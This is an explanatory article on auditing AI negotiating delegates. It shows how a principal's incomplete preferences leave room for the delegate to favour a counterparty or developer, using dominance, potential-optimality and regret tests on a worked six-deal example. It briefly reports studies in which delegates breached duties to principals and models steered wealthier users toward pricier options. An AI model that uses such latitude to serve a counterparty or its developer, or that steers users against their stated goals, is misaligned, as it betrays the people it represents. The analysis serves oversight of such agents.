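# Measuring how much a negotiating AI delegate can give away when its principal's preferences are incomplete

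## What is measured and why incomplete preferences leave room

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates with outsiders for a person or firm. Companies already sell such delegates. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) names Pine AI, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions over the phone, and 11x.ai, which runs outbound sales for sales representatives.

A principal's instructions to its delegate rarely settle everything. A firm may ask for a low price and a flexible contract without saying how much it would pay for a given amount of flexibility. Several quite different deals then fit the instructions, and which one the delegate signs can matter a great deal to the other party. The slack is the difference between the most and the least that the other party could gain from a deal that passes a test of faithfulness.

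### Four roles

The principal is the person or firm the AI agent negotiates for, and the delegate is the AI agent itself. (Economists and lawyers use "agent" for anyone who acts for a principal, software or not.) The counterparty is the party the delegate negotiates with. In Li and Shi's set-up, the principal briefs the delegate with private facts, limits and instructions. The counterparty never sees the briefing and talks to the delegate in a separate channel, where it can probe, flatter or invent a deadline. Their set-up includes only these three parties. The developer, the company that builds or runs the delegate, also matters because it may profit from some deals and not from others, for example through a commission from certain suppliers.

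Slack always has a named beneficiary, which can be the counterparty, the developer or the delegate. It depends on the deals on offer and on what the principal has said, not on anyone's intentions, so it can be measured without deciding whether an AI agent has motives.

Researchers have so far mostly tested delegates for other failings. Li and Shi test whether delegates leak private facts, break limits, concede under pressure or refuse the principal's reasonable requests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as control over information, meaning that the delegate keeps outsiders from inferring the principal's private information and does not let planted content sway its decisions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five duties from American agency law and counts a breach of loyalty only when the delegate accepts terms worse than the principal's reservation value, which is the worst deal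 the principal would accept rather than walk away. In Liu's tests of 17 open-weight models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty. Slack concerns the choices still open to the delegate in the other agreements, where it leaked nothing and stayed inside every limit.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* comes closer to judging the deal itself. It scores the share of the available value that the delegate captured for its user, from 0 for the counterparty's favourite outcome to 1 for the user's. This requires assuming that the delegate has a value function for the user, which in the calendar tasks gives every time slot a number between 0 and 1. Any two slots can then be compared, so the user's preferences leave the delegate room only when slots tie. A principal who writes two lines of instructions does not supply such a function. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026)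 warns that strong aggregate outcomes do not guarantee faithful representation of the principal. When the principal has given only brief instructions, it is also not obvious which outcomes are strong.

### Preferences with gaps

Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory without this assumption, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews the reasons for dropping it. In a negotiation, what is missing is usually the principal's trade-off between issues. The principal may know how it would trade price against flexibility but not have said so, or it may not know.

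A principal often has good reason not to state complete preferences. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) describes Alice, who wants a software agent to pick a phone for her from a huge list of offers. She can rank operating systems, colours and brands separately, but ranking whole phones would take her about as much effort as comparing all the offers herself, which would leave her little need for the agent. *Preference Programming* makes a similar point about decision analysis in general, where complete information may be impossible or too expensive to get.

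In the same paper by Bonatti and colleagues, two musicians offer Bob piano lessons. He does not know whether he prefers Mary's class of three at 20 dollars or Carl's private lesson at 35, and he would have to attend the trial lessons to find out. This differs from finding the two equally good. If Bob were indifferent, he would flip a coin, and one dollar off Mary's price would decide the matter. Because he does not know which he prefers, he would still want a trial lesson after the discount. Bonatti and colleagues also mention that a firm can have incomplete preferences for a further reason, since it is a group of people whose internal debate need not end in a ranking.

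A delegate could press its principal for an exchange rate, but the answer may be unreliable because it may partly depend on how the delegate asks. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment, published by Amos Tversky and colleagues in 1988, that compared a complete clean-up of a polluted beach at $750,000 a year with a partial one at $250,000. When the researchers asked 104 people to choose between the plans, 48% took the complete clean-up. They showed another 170 people one plan in full and asked what missing figure would make the other equally good. Those answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases, so the rate at which people traded money for a clean beach depended on the form of the question.

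Cailloux and Destercke distinguish a ranking that exists but that nobody has recorded from one that does not exist, and they think each reading is legitimate in different settings. If a full ranking exists, some deal was best for the principal (or tied for best), and one more question might have revealed it. Without a full ranking, further questions may reveal nothing, and there may be no fact about which deal the delegate should have taken. The slack is the same in both cases because it depends only on what the principal has said.

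Both can be described in the same way, with a set of utility functions. A utility function gives every deal a number, higher for better deals, and the utility set contains all the functions that fit the principal's statements. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries if the other standard axioms of expected utility hold. *A Method of Multiattribute Decision Making with Incomplete Information* offers a procedure for finding such a set from partial answers.

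### What dominance can rule out

A complete utility function ranks any two plans by assigning each a number, while a partial one settles only some comparisons. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) gives the example of choosing a winter holiday. The Caribbean beats Siberia on both warmth and distance, so if each objective counts separately, it ranks higher however the traveller weighs warmth against distance. Similarly, one deal dominates another if it is at least as good under every function in the utility set and better under at least one. An attainable deal is one the delegate could have reached, and it is undominated if no other attainable deal dominates it.

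A delegate that signs a dominated deal has a hard time defending its choice, because another available deal was at least as good on every reading of the instructions and better on some. An undominated deal is hard for an auditor to fault. If the auditor says the delegate should have signed some other available deal, that deal does not dominate the signed one, so either some function in the utility set ranks the signed deal higher or every function ranks the two equally. The delegate can cite the tie or the function that favors its choice, which nothing the principal has said excludes. The same defense works against any alternative the auditor names.

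Manski (2008) similarly concludes, in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, that when people choose for themselves, any decision rule that respects dominance should count as rational. This standard permits many choices, which does little harm while the chooser has no reason to favour anyone else. But a delegate or its developer can have such a reason, and someone can then profit from the choices the standard leaves open.

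An undominated deal does not prove that the delegate acted faithfully. A transcript may show that it never tried for better terms, and a long run of deals may favour the counterparty exactly where the counterparty has most to gain. But such evidence needs careful interpretation. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) compared identical requests from different users and found that 8 of 13 models steered wealthier users to more expensive options without being asked. They add that the price gap alone does not clearly show whether the user is better or worse off; it plainly goes against the user's wishes only where the user had stated an objective, such as finding the cheapest option.

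### Six deals

Suppose a firm sends a delegate to settle a contract and cares about two issues, price and flexibility. Each package on offer has a score on each issue, from 0 (worst for the firm) to 1 (best). The packages are indivisible, so the firm cannot take half of one and half of another.

| Deal | Price score | Flexibility score | Counterparty's gain (€) | Developer's gain (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
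| A | 1.0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 300 | 40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 600 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 800 | 0 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.6 | 700 | 20 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 50 |

Say that the firm's utility is a weighted average of the two scores, and that the firm has said nothing about the weights. They can then lie anywhere, from everything on price to everything on flexibility. F drops out at once, because B, C and E each beat it on both issues. Nothing else does. With 90% of the weight on price, A comes out best; with 70% it is B, with 30% C, and with 10% D. E never comes first, but each of A, B, C and D scores below it on one issue or the other, so none of them dominates it. (Whether a deal is best under some utility function is a separate question, which *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* treats alongside dominance. A test built on it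 would exclude E.)

Five deals remain after dominated deals are removed. The counterparty gains least from A (€200) and most from D (€800), so its slack is €600. The developer earns €40 from B and nothing from A or D, so its slack is €40. Dominance rules out F, the deal that both the counterparty and the developer would have liked most, and which would have raised the counterparty's slack to €800. But if the delegate signs D when it could have signed A, the counterparty still gains €600 more, and the firm cannot show from the contract that anything went wrong.

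The number of undominated deals, here five, is a poor guide to how much money depends on the delegate's choice. If B and C were removed, three undominated deals would remain (E still dominates F), but the slack would still be €600. If all five remained and the counterparty gained €500 from each, the delegate would have as many defensible choices as before, but the counterparty would be indifferent between them.

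The firm's own possible loss is another quantity, measured in points of utility, whereas the slack is measured in euros. Suppose the firm weighs price and flexibility equally. B and C are then both worth 0.65 to it, more than any other deal, so it loses nothing by either, while the counterparty gets €300 from B and €600 from C. The firm's worst-case loss is also the same for both deals. B would leave it 0.5 short of D if it turned out to care only about flexibility, and C would leave it 0.5 short of A if it turned out to care only about price. A and D each have a possible loss of 1.0, the whole scale. A cap on the firm's possible loss therefore treats A and D alike, although the counterparty's gain differs by €600 between them.

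As long as the delegate signs only undominated deals, a slack of €600 can be read as the most that influence over the delegate is worth to the counterparty. It is not an estimate of damage to the firm. If the counterparty expected deal A, it would pay up to €600 to get deal D instead.

### The order of the measurement

1. Fix the inputs: the attainable set (the deals that the delegate could have reached) and the utility set.
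2. Choose the test that a deal must pass. Dominance is one; others ask whether the deal is best under some function in the utility set, or cap the principal's possible loss. The deals that pass form the passing set.
3. Name a beneficiary and subtract its lowest gain over the passing set from its highest. If it is known which deal a faithful delegate would have signed, count the beneficiary's gain from that deal as well.
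4. Where the deals are too many to list, compute the two extremes by optimisation.
5. Vary the number of issues, the vagueness of the instructions and the loss that the test tolerates, and see how the slack responds.
6. Carry the procedure over to published negotiation benchmarks, and compare the slack available there with how much of it AI agents take.

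## Fixing the inputs: attainable deals and possible preferences

To calculate the slack, someone first has to decide which deals count as alternatives and which utility functions fit the principal's instructions. In the six-deal example, either decision can change the slack by hundreds of euros.

### Which deals the delegate could have reached

The attainable set could contain every conceivable deal, every deal the counterparty would accept, or only the deals the counterparty offered. The arguments for and against each option come from the definition of dominance, not from experiments.

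If every conceivable deal counts as attainable, no real deal can meet the standard. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) describes software agents that settle a contract one issue at a time and keep track of the best agreement still possible. Before they settle the first issue, each agent's best possible agreement gives it its favourite value on every issue. For the firm in the example, that would be a package scoring 1 on both price and flexibility, which dominates all six deals, so none of them passes. Only that package is left, and the counterparty is unlikely to sign it. The slack is zero because a single deal has no spread. This choice makes sense only where every conceivable deal is actually on sale, as with the phone listings that Alice wanted her software agent to search.

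Counting only the deals the counterparty would accept is more realistic, but it requires the counterparty's reservation value. Suppose the six-deal table measures gains relative to what the counterparty would have with no deal and no other customer. It would then accept all six deals, and its slack is €600. If another customer would bring it €250, it would refuse A, and the slack over the undominated deals B, C, D and E is €500. If the other customer would bring it €750, it would accept only D and F. F then passes, because B, C and E no longer count against it. A counterparty that exaggerates its alternatives can therefore make its favourite deal look defensible, so an auditor should not simply take its word for them.

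A stubborn counterparty may also never concede as far as its reservation value, even to a skilled delegate.

Counting only the offers makes a passive delegate look good. If the counterparty opens with F and the delegate accepts at once, F is the only deal in the set, so nothing dominates it and the slack is zero. Yet the counterparty has collected €1,000, more than it could get from any undominated deal among the six. Adding deals can raise or lower the slack, which is zero with F alone, €600 with all six deals, and zero again when the ideal package is added.

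The attainable set also matters for tests that cap the principal's possible loss. *Preference Programming* gives a case with two criteria and no information about their weights. One option scores 0.4 and 0.6, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.3. The first can fall short of the second by at most 0.2, and the second can fall short of the first by at most 0.3, so the first looks safer. Adding a third option that scores 0.8 and 0.1 raises the first option's largest possible loss to 0.4 and leaves the second's at 0.3, so the second now looks safer. A counterparty could therefore change which deal such a test favours by making one more offer.

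For a simulation, the acceptable deals are the best choice, because the designer sets the counterparty's reservation value and can list the deals above it. A real transcript usually contains no reservation value, so an auditor has to start from the offers. But if the counterparty proposed C, worth €600 to it, it would presumably also have accepted D, E and F, which are worth more to it. An auditor who can estimate the counterparty's gains, perhaps from its price list or its contracts with other customers, can add those deals to the set. Anyone who reports slack from the offers alone should also report whether the delegate ever asked for better terms.

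### From statements to weights

The simplest utility functions treat each issue separately and add up the results:

U(deal) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vₖ is the deal's score on issue k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is that issue's weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. When the only issues are price and flexibility, the price weight w is enough to describe the function, because flexibility has weight 1 − w.

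Decision analysts turn a person's statements into limits on these weights and compare the options under every weighting that remains. They call this preference programming. Vetschera (2014), in *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information*, lists four forms of statement, each of which becomes a linear inequality. Applied to the firm's contract, they look like this:

| Form | What the firm says | Constraint | Price weights that remain |
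|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | "Price matters more than flexibility" | w ≥ 1 − w | 0.5 to 1 |
| Ratio | "Price matters at most twice as much" | w ≤ 2(1 − w) | 0 to 0.67 |
| Interval | "Price is between 40 and 60 percent of it" | 0.4 ≤ w ≤ 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Comparison | "I prefer deal B to deal A" | 0.5 + 0.3w ≥ w | 0 to 0.71 |

When the firm makes several statements, only the weights that satisfy all of them remain. Comparisons between contracts can be as informative as percentages. E is worth 0.6 to the firm at any weight, A is worth w, and D is worth 1 − w. If the firm says it would rather have E than A, w can be at most 0.6. If it also says it would rather have E than D, w must be at least 0.4. Together, the two comparisons give the same interval as the third row of the table, from 0.4 to 0.6.

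A weight means little without the range of the scores. If a price score of 0 stands for €100,000 and a score of 1 for €90,000, a price weight of 0.5 means that saving €10,000 is worth as much to the firm as moving from the least to the most flexible contract. If the auditor later rescales the scores so that 0 stands for €95,000, the same weight means that saving only €5,000 is worth that much. The record should therefore show which range the principal had in mind when giving the weight. *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models Under Incomplete Preference* shows that, when preferences are incomplete, many common decision rules rank options differently depending on how the analyst normalises the value function, even though normalising adds no information about preferences.

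"Either is fine" and "I can't say" also need different treatment. If the firm says B and C are equally good, the price weight must be exactly 0.5, so the interval shrinks to a point. If the firm says it cannot compare them, it adds no constraint. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment that let people select several options from a menu, and their choices typically revealed some real indifference. A delegate that asks its principal to compare two deals should therefore offer both answers.

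Statements can also contradict each other. If the firm gives price 40 to 60 percent of the weight and then says that it prefers A to B, which requires a price weight of at least 71 percent, no weight satisfies both statements. *Preference Programming* describes two remedies. An analyst can ask the person to withdraw or change statements until the rest agree, or can show the person what the earlier answers imply before asking each new question. Software can also remove the fewest statements needed to resolve the conflict, but it may discard the one the person was most sure of. Narrow statements rule out more deals but contradict each other more easily. An audit should use statements made before the signing, because a later one may have been chosen to fit the deal.

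### Checking only the corners

Infinitely many weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but checking the extreme points, or corners, of the allowed set is enough. These are the weightings that no mixture of other allowed weightings can produce. The two here are 0.4 on price with 0.6 on flexibility, and 0.6 on price with 0.4 on flexibility.

| Deal | Utility at price weight 0.4 | Utility at price weight 0.6 |
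|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.40 |

B and C each beat the other four deals at both points, but neither beats the other at both. They are the only undominated deals, and the counterparty's slack is €300.

Two points are enough because the gap between any two deals changes linearly with the weight. B leads E by 0.02 at the first point and by 0.08 at the second, so its lead at every weight in between is between those numbers. The same holds with more issues. Pape (2020) explains in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* that analysts can find the non-dominated options by examining the extreme points of the set of possible weights. For example, a principal who ranks price above delivery and delivery above flexibility allows infinitely many weightings but only three extreme points: all the weight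 on price, half each on price and delivery, and a third on each issue.

Some ordinary preference statements allow a set of weights with a gap in it. *Preference Programming with incomplete ordinal information* (Punkka and Salo, 2013) studies statements that link a group of issues to several possible rankings, such as "the most important issue is either price or delivery". This statement allows weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on price, delivery and flexibility, as well as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. But the weights halfway between them, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, contradict the statement because they put flexibility first. One way to handle this is to split the set into a part where price comes first and a part where delivery does, and to require dominance at the corners of both.

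The scores can be uncertain too. In the workshops that Pape studies, participants score each option separately, and their disagreement gives a range for each score. If people in the firm score E's flexibility anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, B and C no longer dominate it. At 0.7, E beats B when the price weight is 0.4 and beats C when it is 0.6. E therefore rejoins the passing set, and the counterparty's slack rises from €300 to €400, although the firm's weights have not changed.

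### What the utility set represents

A set of weights is a special case of what Dubra and colleagues call a multi-utility representation, which uses a set U of utility functions. For two lotteries p and q, the person likes p at least as much as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as much expected utility:

p ≿ q if and only if Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

A certain deal is a lottery with a single outcome. Complete preferences are the special case in which one function is enough.

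Dubra and colleagues prove that, for a compact set of prizes, such a representation exists exactly when preferences satisfy two conditions besides reflexivity and transitivity. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not reverse their ranking, and the ranking must not flip in the limit of a series of small changes. A delegate often chooses between contracts that involve no lotteries. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, develop the theory without expected utility and find that the requirements are surprisingly weak, except when the set of utility functions has to be finite.

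Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. The preferences stay the same if we multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or expand the set to include a weighted average of its functions. None of these changes affects which deals dominate others, but multiplying a function can change maximum regret, because regret is a difference in utility.

Aumann's earlier approach used a single function that respects every preference the person has. Dubra and colleagues object that one cannot recover the original preferences from it. For example, a function with equal weights ranks E above A, but nobody could tell from it whether the firm had ever stated that preference. A developer who gives a delegate one such function has filled in the missing trade-offs for the principal, and an auditor who uses that function to check the delegate will find little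 or no slack.

### Unstated trade-offs and missing ones

Cailloux and Destercke distinguish an unrecorded ranking from a missing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a very similar distinction, calling incompleteness uniquely resolvable if only one completion is possible and multiply resolvable if several are.

If the firm has a price weight of 0.55 but has not stated it, the slack measures how much room the delegate has because the weight is unstated. B is then the best deal for the firm, and signing C loses it 0.03 in utility, even if no one finds out. If the firm states its weight later, an auditor can calculate the loss.

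If the firm has no trade-off, there may be no such loss to calculate. Suppose its finance director puts 80 percent of the weight on price, its operations manager puts 20 percent, and nobody has authority to decide between them. The firm's preferences are then incomplete even though each manager's are complete. All five originally undominated deals remain undominated, and the counterparty's slack is €600. To reduce that slack, the firm would have to reach a decision internally or give the delegate a rule for handling deals the firm cannot rank, such as bringing them back for a decision.

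In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) found that 39% of subjects expressed incomplete preferences when offered gambles for money. Subjects were paid according to preferences estimated from their choices, rather than according to the choices themselves. The level of incompleteness was about the same among subjects who were certain of their beliefs, so doubt about the odds is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share could be quite different for contracts, but an auditor still should not assume that a principal who leaves a trade-off open has one in mind.

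### Too narrow or too wide

A utility set that is too narrow leaves out functions that the principal's statements allow, possibly including the principal's true preferences. This tends to make the measured slack too small. A deal that beats another under every function in a set cannot lose to it under a subset, so narrowing the set adds no undominated deals, except where deals tie.

People often make this mistake by replacing a vague statement with an exact number. For this reason, *Preference Programming* criticises methods that turn a ranking of issues into exact weights. If the firm says only that price matters more, the weight on price can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Across that range, both A and B are undominated, and the counterparty has a slack of €100. Using only the centre of the range, 0.75, makes A alone best and gives a slack of zero.

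New information can make a single-value guess worse. If the firm's true price weight is 0.45 and it has said nothing, the midpoint of 0.5 is close. If the firm then correctly says that price matters at most twice as much as flexibility, the midpoint falls to 0.33, which is further from the truth. Vetschera calls such cases information anomalies and found them quite often in simulations of methods for deriving a full ranking. The set of possible weights does not have this problem, because a correct statement never removes the true weight from it.

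A set of possible preferences that is too narrow can also make a faithful delegate look disloyal. If the firm's true price weight is 0.75, A is its best deal. But an auditor who assumes a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would find that B dominates A and fault the delegate for signing A.

If the set of possible preferences is too wide, it includes functions the principal has already ruled out, which inflates the slack. An auditor who overlooks the firm's statement that price carries 40 to 60 percent of the weight would report €600 instead of €300, because they would treat A and D as defensible when the statement excludes them. If the wording is ambiguous, the auditor can compute the slack under a strict and a generous reading and report both. Widening the set inflates the slack when deals are judged by dominance. Under a fixed cap on maximum regret, it can reduce the slack instead, because a wider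 set can raise a deal's maximum possible loss but never lower it, so fewer deals may pass.

### Issues that interact

Even a set that allows every possible weight is too narrow if a deal's value is not a weighted sum of separate scores for each issue. Li and colleagues give the example of a research group choosing a standard computer, which prefers Windows XP to Linux if the machine has an Intel processor. If the group would prefer Linux on any other processor, no weights and scores can describe its preferences, because an additive function makes the difference in value between Windows and Linux the same for every processor. The group's ranking of operating systems changes with the processor, so it is not preferentially independent of the processor.

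Interactions between issues can matter even when a better score on one issue never makes a deal worse. Suppose a contract is only as good to the firm as its lower score, because the firm has little use for a cheap contract that doesn't let it adjust its orders or a flexible one it cannot afford. E is worth 0.6, B and C are worth 0.5, and the other deals are worth less. E is therefore the firm's best deal, although no additive weights put it first, and both B and C dominate it with a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If the auditor adds this function to those additive ones, E passes, and the counterparty's slack rises from €300 to €400.

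Sometimes merging the issues that interact is enough. Processor and operating system can become one issue, with a separate score for each combination, and the auditor can then weight the resulting issues as before. When there are only a few deals, the auditor can do without weights. The auditor assigns each of the six deals an unknown utility, and a statement such as "I prefer B to C" becomes the constraint that B's utility is at least as high as C's. This soon becomes impractical as the number of issues grows, since ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 deals.

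For larger problems, Li and colleagues use CP-nets, diagrams that record how the principal's preference on one issue depends on how others are settled. The principal only has to say which option it prefers on each issue in each relevant case. The utility set then contains every function consistent with those answers. The set usually remains wide unless the principal also compares some whole deals, because the answers don't show how much one issue is worth in terms of another.

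## Choosing the test a deal must pass

After fixing the attainable deals and the utility set, an auditor has to choose a test: dominance, being best under some function in the utility set, or a cap on the principal's possible loss. If the firm has said nothing about its weights, the counterparty's slack in the six-deal example can range from zero to €800, depending on the test and how strictly the auditor applies it.

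### Three tests and how to check them

Let X be the set of attainable deals, W the set of weightings that fit the principal's statements, and u(x, w) the utility of deal x under weighting w.

A deal x passes the dominance test if no other deal in X dominates it. The auditor compares x with each rival y by looking for the weighting least favourable to y:

minimise u(y, w) − u(x, w) over all w in W

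If the minimum is negative, x is better than y at some weighting, so y does not dominate x. If the minimum is zero or more, the auditor maximises the same difference, and y dominates x if the maximum is positive. If the maximum is also zero, the two deals tie at every weighting. Both problems are linear programs in the weights, which standard software solves quickly. When the principal has said nothing about weights, the test reduces to Pareto optimality, so x passes unless another deal is at least as good on every issue and better on at least one.

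A deal passes the second test if it is potentially optimal, meaning that it is best, or ties for best, at some weighting in W. Wilson, Razak and Marinescu (2015), in *Computing possibly optimal solutions for multi-objective constraint optimisation with tradeoffs*, call this "possibly optimal" and count it among the most important notions of optimality when options are only partly ordered. One linear program per deal is enough:

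maximise δ over all w in W, subject to u(x, w) − u(y, w) ≥ δ for every other deal y in X

Here δ is x's lead over its closest rival. If the largest possible lead is negative, x is never best. If it is positive, x is the only best deal at some weighting. Toffano and Wilson (2022) call such a deal possibly strictly optimal in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*. If the largest possible lead is zero, x can only tie for first place, and another deal may dominate it. For example, if the counterparty added a seventh deal that scored 1.0 on price and 0.2 on flexibility, that deal would dominate A. The two would still tie when price carries all the weight, so A would remain potentially optimal.

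The regret test limits what the principal could lose. Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, build the definition in stages. Adapted to utilities, it starts with the most the principal could lose by getting x instead of one particular rival y:

PMR(x, y) = the largest value of u(y, w) − u(x, w) over all w in W

The maximum regret of x is the largest of these losses:

MR(x) = the largest value of PMR(x, y) over all y in X

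A deal passes if MR(x) is no greater than the regret tolerance. Computing MR(x) requires one linear program for each rival. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) points out that software can instead find the worst case term by term if each unknown number has its own upper and lower bound and no constraint connects them. This works for separately estimated scores at fixed weights, but not for weights that must add up to 1.

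### Where checking the corners is enough

The regret test, like the dominance test, only requires checking the corners of W, because the gap between two deals is linear in the weights and so is largest at a corner.

You can find a deal's maximum regret by hand by subtracting its utility from the best available utility at each corner and taking the largest difference. If any weight is allowed, the corners are price weights of 0 and 1. The best deal has a utility of 1 at each corner (D at 0 and A at 1), and E has a utility of 0.6 at both, so E's maximum regret is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

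Testing for potential optimality requires the full linear program, because it depends on a deal's smallest shortfall from the best available deal, which can reach zero anywhere. The regret test needs only the corners, because it depends on the largest shortfall, which always occurs at a corner. Here, only D and A are best at the two corners, while B and C are best at weights in between, so an auditor who checked only the corners for potential optimality would wrongly reject B and C.

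Comparing each deal's range of utilities is a shortcut for testing dominance, but it can miss dominated deals when the weights are uncertain. Pape gives a rule of this kind, under which one option beats another if its lowest possible value is at least as high as the other's highest. He applies it where the weights are settled and only the scores are uncertain. For example, if the price weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, B is worth between 0.62 and 0.68, and a copy of B with a flexibility score of 0.45 instead of 0.5 is worth between 0.59 and 0.66. The rule doesn't detect that B dominates the copy because the ranges overlap, even though B is better at every weight.

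### Results for the six deals

The table applies the tests first with any price weight allowed, and then with a price weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Deal | Undominated (any weight) | Potentially optimal (any weight) | Maximum regret (any weight) | Undominated (0.4 to 0.6) | Potentially optimal (0.4 to 0.6) | Maximum regret (0.4 to 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | No | No | 0.28 |
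| B | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.06 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.06 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | No | No | 0.28 |
| E | Yes | No | 0.4 | No | No | 0.08 |
| F | No | No | 0.6 | No | No | 0.28 |

A regret test can admit deals that dominance rules out, because it measures how far a deal falls short of the best one. With the narrower weights, a tolerance of 0.28 admits all six deals, including F, which falls no further short than A or D. The counterparty's slack is then €800, compared with €300 under dominance.

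A regret limit can also reject undominated deals. With any weight allowed, a tolerance of 0.6 admits F and excludes A and D. A firm that turned out to care only about flexibility would lose the whole scale by signing A, but only 0.6 by signing F. The dominance test protects the firm from a deal that is worse than another on every reading of its instructions, while the regret limit protects it from a deal that is very bad on one reading.

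### Whether a compromise should pass

When any weight is allowed, the tests' results differ most for E. It is never the best deal, and it comes closest at equal weights, where it scores 0.05 less than B and C. But it has the lowest maximum regret of all the deals.

Toffano and Wilson give an argument for leaving E out. They ask which options one can delete from a menu without lowering the best available utility in any scenario. They show that, for linear utilities and a convex set of weights, the possibly strictly optimal options form the unique smallest menu with this property if no two options are equivalent. Here that menu is A, B, C and D. A firm that learned its own weights before choosing from this menu would always do as well as if E were also available.

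But a delegate usually signs one deal before anybody has settled the weights, so the firm cannot choose among the deals later. The signed deal therefore has to be judged by how it would turn out under each weighting, and E's worst case is the least bad. E is still not the obvious choice, because B and C would be worth 0.65 on average, and E only 0.6, if every price weight from 0 to 1 were equally likely. But an auditor who fails a delegate for signing E is penalising caution, which the firm's instructions do not forbid.

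Excluding E also relies on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. In the earlier case where a contract is only as good as its lower score, E comes first. Benabbou and colleagues present a set of undominated solutions, only two of which a weighted sum can select. They find better-balanced compromises with a Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of issues as well as to single ones. The Choquet integral is linear in its own weights, so the linear programs above still work, although the number of weights grows quickly with the number of issues.

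*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) proposes a ranking method that can put such a compromise first even though it uses only weighted sums. In its example, three undominated alternatives tie until three more are added, and then the middle one of the original three ranks highest. But if the added alternatives lay close to one of the outer two, that one could rank highest instead, so extra offers can sway this ranking just as they can a regret test.

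The case for E weakens if the parties can mix deals. A fair coin toss between B and C gives the firm an expected score of 0.65 on each issue, which beats E at every weighting. Splitting the order equally between B's terms and C's has the same effect if its scores are the average of theirs. According to *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026), the undominated points that are the sole best choice for some positive weights are exactly the corner points of the region formed by all the mixtures and everything worse than them. A, B, C and D are such corners, and E lies inside the region.

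In *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025) prove a general version of this result for problems in which linear constraints define the feasible solutions and any mixture of two solutions is also feasible. In these problems, a solution is undominated exactly when it is best under some set of strictly positive weights. So when deals are fully divisible and the principal has said nothing about the weights, the dominance test rejects any compromise that is not best under any such weights.

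The six packages are indivisible, so E stays undominated unless the firm accepts a lottery. Before the toss, the lottery between B and C has a maximum regret of 0.35, slightly lower than E's. After the toss, the firm holds B or C, each with a maximum regret of 0.5. An auditor should count a lottery as attainable only if the principal would have let the delegate use it.

### The lowest workable tolerance

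If the regret tolerance is too low, every deal fails. The lowest tolerance that any deal can meet is the minimax regret, the smallest maximum regret in the attainable set:

MMR = the smallest value of MR(x) over all x in X

In the example, the minimum slack is 0.4 if any weight is allowed and 0.06 if the price weight must be from 0.4 to 0.6. An auditor who set the tolerance at 0.05 would therefore fault the delegate whatever deal it signed.

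*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) describes a system that must choose for a user, knowing only that the user's utility function lies in some feasible set. Under the minimax regret rule, the system should take the decision with the smallest maximum regret, which limits the user's loss even if an adversary picks the function. The paper uses maximum regret to choose one decision, whereas an auditor with a regret tolerance uses it to decide which choices to excuse. A delegate that had to follow the minimax rule would have almost no latitude. If any weight were allowed, it would have to sign E. With the narrower weights, B and C tie, so it could sign either, and the counterparty's slack would still be €300.

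Hyafil and Boutilier also apply the idea to strategic settings, where the people whose preferences are unknown may misreport them. In one example, an arbitrator decides whether a painting goes to a husband, his wife or a museum, or is burned. Each spouse values getting the painting at 100 if strongly attached to it and at 2 if hardly attached. The arbitrator wants to maximise the couple's combined utility but does not know how attached they are. Without payments between the parties, the best rule that gives both spouses a reason to answer truthfully uses lotteries and has a maximum regret of 27.7. In a second experiment, with auctions designed to maximise revenue, the maximum regret was 0.3264 when each bidder had five possible valuations and 0.1797 when only three of those were possible.

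More information about the principal can also lower the minimax regret. Benabbou and colleagues note that adding preference statements never raises it, and they describe a procedure that keeps asking questions until the regret falls below a chosen tolerance. In each question, the principal compares the deal that currently has the lowest maximum regret with the rival deal that produces that regret.

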